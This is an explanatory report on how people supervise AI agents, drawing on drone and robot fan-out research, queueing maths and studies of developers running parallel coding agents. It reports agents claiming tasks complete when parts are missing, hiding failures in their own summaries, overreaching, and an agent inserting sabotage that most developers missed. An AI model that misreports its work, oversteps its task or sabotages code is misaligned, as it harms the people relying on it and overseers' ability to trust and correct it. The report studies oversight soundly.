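| What the overseer approves | A mistake they could catch | A mistake they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that no deposit may exceed €1,000 | An €8,000 payment | An €800 deposit to the wrong hotel |
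| A plan for the whole task | Paying a deposit before comparing hotels | A daily rate misread during the comparison |
| One payment of €800 | An unfamiliar recipient | Choosing the hotel because of the misread rate |
| The payment, with the prices behind the choice | The misread rate | A cheaper hotel that the agent never contacted |
| A day's emails, held until evening | Two hotels given different dates | A deadline that passed at noon |

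No unit covers every row, but the units differ in how much attention they need. A precise rule needs almost none once the overseer has written it, so it makes sense to start with such rules and spend the time saved on requests that need context. A rule of "ask" for everything saves very little. The case for adding context is stronger than the case for any particular layout. The volunteers caught many more violations once they had the instruction and the history, while rearranging those facts gave a smaller and less certain gain.

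Mistakes were much more common in all of these experiments than they usually are. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and half of the requests or answers were wrong in both Hossain and colleagues' experiment and the last Microsoft study. Volunteers refused 14 percent of safe requests when the facts were arranged by effect. If only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous and people kept refusing at the same rates, about 1 refusal in 190 would stop anything harmful. An overseer would soon learn to refuse less, just as screening radiologists recalled fewer women as a session went on, and would probably miss more real dangers as a result.

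The volunteers also had nothing to lose and no work of their own to do. They judged instructions that someone else had written, so a reminder of the original request may have helped them more than it would help the person who made the request. That difference may disappear once the person is running ten agents and has forgotten what each was told. None of the volunteers answered more than 18 prompts in the experiments on rules and consequences, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more. A well-written account of consequences might hold people's attention for longer than a command does, or it might become just as familiar after 50 prompts.

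## Drone operators and the number of machines one person can supervise

People in the experiments on rules and consequences supervised one agent at a time. For more than twenty years, robotics researchers have studied fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work. One reason is that armed forces wanted a single operator to control several drones instead of needing a team for each.

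### Neglect time and interaction time

A robot that its user ignores will sooner or later get stuck or go off course. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define its neglect time as the time before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to find out what is wrong. The formula is:

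fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work unattended for 10 minutes (its neglect time) and each intervention takes 2 minutes. The operator can help five other robots during those 10 minutes, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is 10/2 + 1 = 6. A car has a neglect time of almost zero, so one person cannot drive two cars at once.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* by giving people 18 simulated robots, more than they could use, and measuring how many were moving on average during a search for ten targets in a maze. Eight people at a time raced for prizes, because some earlier participants had taken their payment without trying very hard.

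| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Robots kept moving, dense obstacles | Robots kept moving, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bouncing | Bounces off and keeps heading for its goal | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planning | Plans a way round obstacles within sensor range | 5.1 | 9.1 |

All three types had the same controls, so the difference came mainly from how long each could run between commands. With fewer obstacles, the planning robots ran almost five times as long as the simple ones. Users also kept fewer planning robots moving in the dense maze, 4.0 instead of 5.1, when they had to scroll around a smaller screen.

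A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. A slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it has a longer neglect time. Users kept 4.4 bouncing robots moving at the lowest speed and 1.6 at five times that speed, but together the fast robots covered about 1.8 times as much ground.

Neglect time also depends on the user. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. Real users intervened much sooner, because they saw dead ends coming or did not trust the robot with a distant goal. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the time a robot can work alone from the time its user thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage.

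### Waiting for the operator

The formula assumes that each machine needs help at the exact moment the operator finishes with another. In practice, two machines may need help at once, or one may need help without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

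With 10 minutes of neglect time, 2 of interaction and 2 of waiting, the fan-out falls from 6 to 10/4 + 1 = 3.5.

The formula treats waiting as extra interaction time. That is reasonable if the operator is doing nothing because they haven't noticed the problem. But a machine in a queue waits because the operator is working on another one, so the formula counts those minutes twice. Cummings and Mitchell intended it as a more conservative upper limit and did not claim it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

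They measured the waiting with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two 30-minute sessions. One session had 7 events that required a change of plan, and the other had 13. The participants were split into four groups of three, and each group used a different display. The displays ranged from a plain table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

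Drones spent an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds waiting for an operator who had not noticed a problem. In typical cases, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or failed to redirect one that flew into a dangerous area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one, where total waiting in both sessions also includes the time a drone waited while the operator was dealing with it. The software recorded a problem as unnoticed if the operator was not doing anything, so operators may have spent some of that time thinking.

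Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest drop for the display that fired automatically. Another display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and long queues formed late in the session. Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain, but a tool meant to save attention could plausibly use it up in this way.

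### Why delays grow suddenly

Waiting time depends on how many machines there are, so it cannot be measured once and applied to any number of them. Let ρ be the load, the share of the operator's time that requests for help require. In a simple queue, requests arrive at random, interventions vary randomly in length, and the operator handles one at a time. The average wait before an intervention starts is:

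average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average length of an intervention

When an operator is busy 50 percent of the time, a machine that needs help waits for the length of one intervention. The wait grows to four interventions at 80 percent and nine at 90 percent. Going from 80 to 90 percent adds an eighth to the operator's work but more than doubles the wait.

Delays grow this quickly because operators can catch up only in their spare time. Suppose a few difficult problems leave 10 minutes of work waiting. At 50 percent load, half of each minute is spare, so the operator needs about 20 minutes to clear the backlog. At 90 percent load it takes about 100 minutes, and other difficult problems will often arrive before then.

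This effect is weaker when machines stop while they wait, because a stopped machine makes no new requests. The table uses the earlier example of 10 minutes of neglect time and 2 minutes of interaction time, both varying randomly. In the second column, each machine sends a request every 12 minutes on average, even if the operator has not answered the last one. In the other columns, a machine that sends a request does nothing until the operator has helped it.

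| Machines | Average wait if requests keep coming | Average wait if machines stop | Operator's time busy if machines stop | Machines working on average if machines stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 47% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 60% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 72% | 3.6 |
| 6 | grows without limit | 2.8 minutes | 81% | 4.0 |
| 8 | grows without limit | 5.2 minutes | 93% | 4.6 |
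| 10 | grows without limit | 8.4 minutes | 98% | 4.9 |

At the theoretical fan-out of 6, the queue never stabilizes if machines keep sending requests while they wait for the operator. If each machine instead stops until the operator responds, the wait is under 3 minutes, but on average two of the six are not working. Going from six machines to ten adds less than one working machine and leaves the operator with almost no free time. An overseer could easily miss this, because ten agents look more productive than six even when half of them are waiting.

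### The number people managed and the 70 percent limit

Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to earlier experiments that mixed watching with intervening. In its own experiment, 24 people watched three to nine simulated self-driving vehicles on suburban roads modelled on Coventry. Their only task was to notice when a vehicle might need help and pass it to a separate remote operator.

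Participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles and understood the situation best with five. They could handle up to nine for short periods without a significant drop in performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage, often misjudging which situations needed a person and handing over vehicles unnecessarily. Coventry University says five keeps operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. Participants never had to solve the problems they spotted, so someone who also had to solve them would probably manage fewer vehicles.

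Limiting the share of time an operator is busy may be more useful than limiting the number of machines, because it also accounts for how much help each machine needs. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A limit near 70 percent is plausible under the queueing formula, in which the average wait rises from 2.3 times the length of an average intervention at 70 percent load to 4 times at 80 percent. But the wait rises smoothly, with no sudden change at 70 percent, and how long a wait is acceptable depends on what happens to a machine while it waits.

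In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) counts operators as busy only when they are doing specific tasks, which excludes monitoring. An operator who is busy 70 percent of the time may therefore spend much of the other 30 percent watching for the next problem. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing robots, and their results suggested that people may be more effective below their maximum load.

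A 70 percent limit would leave the overseer 42 minutes of each hour to answer requests from AI agents that each make 6 an hour. The maximum would fall from ten agents to seven if each request takes one minute to answer, and from three to two if each takes three minutes.

### Long, quiet shifts

Operators can lose attention even when their workload is low. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that operators of the Predator, an American military drone, worked shifts of up to 12 hours and spent most of that time watching and waiting.

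Hart reproduced these conditions with 30 people, who each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets, and the operator had to approve the destruction of hostile ones. The software prompted operators to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat in groups of three but worked separately, and they could talk, eat, read, or use their phones and the internet.

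The required tasks took only about 4.5 minutes, or 1.9 percent of the session. Participants spent about 27 minutes, or 11.4 percent, on tasks because they gave themselves extra work, such as more searches and changes of plan. Those who added more work found targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked the targets less well, apparently because the changes interrupted the automatic tracking. Having too little to do led people to interfere, as it did with the participants who watched only three self-driving vehicles.

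Video recordings showed that participants focused on the screen for 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22 percent, and paid it no attention for the remaining 44 percent. Focused attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. Five of the 30 participants destroyed neither of the two hostile targets in four hours, while more than a third destroyed both. Participants who focused more tended to do better, but the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance.

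Distraction was not always harmful. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Participants also generally responded faster to the system's prompts as the session went on, even as their attention declined. Practice may explain this, but the result also suggests that a clear prompt can get the attention of someone who has stopped watching.

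The second-best participant in Hart's study spent about two hours arguing about politics with a woman in his group, but he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, she turned to a project on her own laptop instead of checking the vehicles, and she was not among the top performers. His frequent glances at the screen may explain why he did better, but one person chosen after the results were known is very weak evidence.

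In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, a follow-up experiment, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to produce the same habit in other people. Nine participants completed two four-hour sessions, one of them with chimes at programmed times to draw their attention back to the screen. The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, and the average score was slightly lower with them. Some participants found the chimes confusing when they were already working.

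These nine people were distracted only 12 percent of the time, so the chimes had little to improve. Only the most distracted person seemed to respond to them. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below the group's average without them. But his own score was still lower with chimes than without, although the session with chimes was also his first. Scheduled reminders might still help people who are distracted more often, but this experiment was too small and its participants too attentive to show whether they do.

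### What carries over to AI agents

The calculations about waiting apply well to agents that stop and ask for permission. An agent waiting for permission usually loses only time, while a drone that needs help may be flying towards danger. The overseer can therefore accept longer waits, unless there is a deadline, such as a hotel room held only until noon. Software can also notify the overseer as soon as an agent stops, which should remove much of the unnoticed waiting that Cummings and Mitchell observed.

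Interaction time is harder to apply to AI agents. The fan-out formula assumes similar machines with independent tasks, and each of Cummings and Mitchell's operators supervised four identical drones on one kind of mission. An overseer may have one agent comparing hotels and another drafting a contract, and switching between them probably takes longer than switching between identical drones. Developers running parallel coding sessions also have to make such switches. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how much of their operators' interaction time went into remembering the situation, so their results don't provide an estimate of it.

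Neglect time fits agents least well, because it assumes that somebody can see when performance has become unacceptable. A robot that hits a wall stops moving, but an agent that misreads a hotel's daily rate carries on comparing prices and produces a table that looks finished. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's own report can conceal failures. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a milder version of this problem in robots, which can approach a target quickly while heading into a dead end. Their users could often see the dead end on a map, but an overseer who reads only an agent's summary has no equivalent of that map.

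Measuring an agent's neglect time by how long it runs without asking for help can therefore give a fan-out that is far too high. Suppose the charity's agent works for 58 minutes and the overseer spends 2 minutes reading its summary. The formula gives 58/2 + 1 = 30 agents. If the overseer needs 15 minutes to read enough of the record to find the misread rate, the formula gives 58/15 + 1, or about 5, for the same agent. A person supervising 30 such agents would have no sign of a problem until a hotel sent its invoice.

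The interval rule suits such agents better because it does not depend on how long they run without asking for help. In its example, each agent needed a 5-minute review about every 77 minutes. If the agents needed no other attention, one person could in theory review about 15 of them, or 10 if reviews could take up at most 70 percent of that person's time. Both figures are too high if the reviewer misses some mistakes.

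## Developers supervising several coding agents

Developers who run coding agents side by side mostly stop at two to four, although in theory the interval rule lets one person review 10 or 15. They have largely worked out for themselves when to check the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on their habits. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users still had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

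### From approving each action to stepping in

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic counted a turn as lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

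Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. A new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because each prompt is already a chance to say no. An experienced user lets the agent work and checks on it when something looks wrong or the agent asks a question. If the user judges well, this saves attention that would mostly have gone to harmless requests.

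The rise may also reflect who became an experienced user. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which need more correction whoever is supervising.

The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake and the user interrupts 90 turns. The interruption rate would be 9 percent whether all 90 interruptions fell in turns with a mistake or none did. Someone would have to examine the uninterrupted turns to tell the difference.

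In about 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or add context in about 3 percent of turns (0.09 × 0.32).

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and an agent is easy to watch for that long. The longest 1 in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. An overall interruption rate is almost useless for judging how well people supervise those long runs, where an early mistake has the most time to spread.

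Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study supports the claim about friction, since experienced users avoid such approvals when they can, but it did not compare how many harmful actions got through with and without required approval. The same figures would also mean something different today, because auto mode has become more common and a session without manual approval may now just reflect the default.

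### When the agent asks

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), clarify a vague request (13 percent), or get a missing password or other access (12 percent). Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval before acting.

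These questions are a form of event-driven review that takes little of the developer's attention, because the agent has already found the point where it needs a person. The agent asks more of them on harder tasks, which suggests that they are not random. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as planning mode may affect the count. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons, and the researchers could not read the underlying sessions because of privacy rules.

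*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and suggests that users had to compensate with manual oversight. In 41 percent of cases, agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code that went into the project.

An agent is also unlikely to ask about a problem it has not detected. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks from 35 open-source projects. On average, the models resolved 60.7 percent of the tasks as written. The figure fell to 14.8 percent when solutions also had to avoid defects that the task didn't mention and the projects' maintainers later found and fixed. The test examined the finished code, so it can't show whether an agent would have asked a useful question if a user had been available.

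Agents can miss a problem even when the record of their run contains evidence of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run, or at step 36 of a 200-step task.

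These percentages probably make agents look worse than they are, because runs in which an agent noticed its error and recovered would usually have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. Most of the runs also involved answering research questions rather than writing code. Still, the results suggest a possible trigger for human review. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent monitor reading the evidence the agents ignored could have caught many of these errors, although they did not build and test one.

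People seem to be less involved in agents' most complex tasks. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, and 67 percent did in highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier used to identify human involvement sometimes reported it where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so oversight depends more on the agent's questions and any later review.

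### Two to four sessions at once

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers in June 2026 about running several coding agents in parallel. Most worked with two to four sessions at once, and eight described running three, the most common number. Each developer's maximum ranged from three to eight, though one also described giving small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. Parallel sessions took up about 45 percent of their coding time.

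The developers usually started a second agent to use the time they spent waiting for the first, but all 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not change the same files. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Ten of the 14 developers arranged their screens so that every session was visible at a glance. Even so, developers often discovered that an agent had stopped some time earlier with a question or an error. The events they missed most reliably were the ones that most needed an immediate response. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators also failed to notice when drones were waiting for them.

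Developers also lost track of what they had asked for. One became absorbed in one window and then could not remember or find the instructions given in another. Seven kept written notes of decisions and results, partly for themselves and partly to feed into the agent's next session. One of them described reading these notes instead of the code, which saves time but makes the check depend on what a person or agent wrote down.

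Long and colleagues recruited people who regularly ran parallel sessions, so the interviewees were unusually experienced. All worked in the same research organisation, half of them as PhD interns. The range of two to four is what a few enthusiasts found workable in mid-2026, and it may differ for developers with less practice or better agents.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, to help with these problems. Before the agents start, it suggests which tasks can run together and which would conflict. While they run, it records what each agent has done and shows on a dashboard which are working, finished or waiting for an answer. The developer still talks to each agent in its own window.

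Sixteen developers, most with limited experience of parallel sessions, tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each had two 20-minute sessions, one with the tool and one without, to complete six tickets (small, specified coding tasks) in each of two projects. The order of the sessions and the project paired with the tool varied between participants. The last four rows of the table are the participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

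| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63 percent, and participants used about one more agent at peak. The gain may be an underestimate, because 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with the tool and had no more to do. The experiment tested the planning, records and dashboard together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

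The small increases in control and in success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The same people reported very large improvements in noticing and tracking, so the tool helped much more with knowing what the agents were doing than with changing it.

### Tracking agents and verifying their work

A dashboard can show that an agent has finished, but to check whether the work is right, the developer needs the original requirement, the code and usually a test that would fail if the code were wrong.

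Participants in the ParallelPilot study could hand in a ticket without reviewing their agents' code, and the researchers checked only that each reported completion matched a real change. When asked whether the agents' output was easier to verify with or without ParallelPilot, nine participants saw no difference, four said with it and three said without it.

If the developer also spent five minutes reviewing each ticket, the tool's throughput gain would shrink from 63 percent to about 20 percent. At the average rates in the table, a ticket took 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 with it, so review would raise the totals to 8.7 and 7.2 minutes. With the tool, the developer would spend more than twice as long on review as on everything else.

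Easier tracking may make verification harder. Some participants said they had stayed familiar with the work by figuring out for themselves what each agent had done, and that they lost some of this familiarity when the tool did it for them. One said they became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely because the display encouraged moving on to the next step. These comments come from a few people who had used a new tool for 20 minutes, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that people who stop doing a task become less able to take it over.

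*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 58 percent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59 percent said the same about understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Most also said that agents reduced their workload, so they apparently found the supervision worth the effort. But 41 percent said agents often reported tasks as complete when parts were missing or broken, so a "completed" label is weak evidence that the code works.

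A developer who accepts an agent's work without checking it and starts the next task can carry errors into later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the one before. Agents working without human review completed 51 percent of the chains on average, while the same agents completed 66 to 84 percent of the individual requests. They failed far more often when the existing code was unverified than when it was known to be sound. Reviewing a task before starting others that depend on it therefore protects the later work too, so a developer short of time might review such tasks first.

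### Plans, tests and quick looks

Developers look for something quicker to read when reading everything takes too long. Dhanorkar and Passi found several such shortcuts among the 17 developers they interviewed in July and August 2025. Hardly any watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They relied mainly on reviewing the result, which could take a lot of reading. If an agent fixed one fault, the developer had to reread the whole change in case the agent had altered something else.

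One shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. Developers who had spent time agreeing on a plan then judged the output largely by whether the plan looked sensible. This fails if the agent departs from the plan or makes a mistake while following it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, the agent followed its plan but made a mistake when estimating the price of an aquarium ticket.

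Another was to accept code because it passed its tests. Tests are much better evidence than a plan because they run the code, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read it. But it is hard to know whether the tests are good enough. Some developers had the agent write them, so one misunderstanding of the request could produce both the wrong code and a test that the wrong code passes.

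Developers also skimmed summaries for anything odd, and they trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same question to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. If each agent missed a given fault 40 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it 16 percent of the time. If they always missed the same faults, both would miss it 40 percent of the time, and the second agent would make the developer more confident without catching any more faults.

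These shortcuts can be sensible when little is at stake. Several developers let agents run freely on prototypes, while one read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system. Twelve of the 17 worked for one technology company, and they gave agents fairly small tasks, which made skimming safer than it would be after a 45-minute run. Dhanorkar and Passi did not count the mistakes each shortcut missed.

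### Confidence and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* counted mistakes as 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

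Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking developers how confident they are would therefore be a poor way to decide which work needs another look.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The researchers traced how far each participant got towards finding such evidence.

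| What the participant did | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. Only six of the 43 failures came from people who relied on the required tests alone. In another 23, participants made extra checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own work. These participants were making an effort, unlike reviewers who rubber-stamp, and a log of their activity would have looked like careful review.

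Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went to the repair itself, so the figures don't show that spending five more minutes would have revealed the defect. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the beginner and advanced groups each had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

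Scrutiny may fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the drop is real, a team could require closer review of the agent's next five tasks after an incident, even if the first looks fine, rather than rely on developers to stay alert.

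Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to notice. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. When a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the alert.

### Ten steps or fewer

Many organisations avoid long unsupervised runs. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people working on 86 agent systems that were in use or in pilot trials, in fields including banking, technology and corporate services. Of these systems, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Twenty interviews with development teams suggested that teams chose short runs deliberately, giving up some capability to keep their agents reliable.

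Short runs are more likely to finish without an error. If each step is 99 percent reliable, ten steps will all be right about 90 percent of the time, and 200 steps about 13 percent of the time. But splitting a 200-step job into runs of ten takes 20 interventions. If each takes a minute, an overseer with 30 minutes available would spend two-thirds of that time on one agent.

The survey does not show what people did when they intervened, which could range from inspecting all ten steps to only typing the next request. Every question was optional, so the 68 percent may come from fewer than 86 answers. The data date from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed estimates for a field that is changing quickly.

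Experienced users of coding agents seem to want fewer interruptions, at planned points. In a survey of 21 such users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, while only two wanted to hear from it solely when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, which 13 shared, was subtle bugs that pass review. A milestone gives them a finished piece of work to examine, but the survey did not test whether people find more bugs by reviewing at milestones.

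### How many agents one person can check

No study described here varied the number of AI agents and counted the errors that people missed, so none shows whether a person with four agents catches as many mistakes per agent as a person with two. The interviews show how many sessions some developers choose to run, and the ParallelPilot experiment shows that a better display can raise that number by about one without slowing the work. The experiment on simulated self-driving vehicles varied the number of vehicles from three to nine, but a vehicle in trouble is easier to see than a silent defect in code.

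Reid and colleagues warn of "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more activity than their overseers can properly examine. They argue that it can begin long before any failure gets through, because people keep approving work after they stop scrutinising it. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the point at which saturation begins.

A rough calculation suggests where that point might be. Suppose each agent finishes a task every 20 minutes and a proper review takes five. Each agent then needs 15 minutes of review an hour, so four agents would fill the developer's whole hour, and a limit of 70 percent would allow only two. This is close to the number of sessions that the interviewees ran, but the inputs are guesses. If each task took an hour instead, the developer could review eight agents under the 70 percent limit.

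Developers can supervise more work by having agents do some of the reviewing. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to agents more extensively than any other kind of supervision. Some still read the work themselves after several rounds of automated review, because they believed that people and agents catch different errors. That may be true of code, but in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. If agents and people tend to miss the same defects in code, a second reviewer of either kind will catch fewer additional defects than developers expect.

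A team could measure its own limit by planting known errors in the work its reviewers see. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing how many of these errors reviewers catch under their normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference estimates how many errors they miss because of the load. The same method could compare developers running two agents with developers running four, provided the team assigned the number of agents at random. Otherwise the best developers might choose to run the most agents, which would hide any harm from the extra load.

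Such a comparison would need about 350 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40 to 30 percent. The 71 silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, divided between two groups, would reliably reveal only a difference of more than 30 percentage points. Twenty developers who each received two planted errors a week would need about 18 weeks to produce the 700 results required for both groups. They would also learn to expect the errors and probably check more carefully than usual, so the test could overstate how much they catch in ordinary work.
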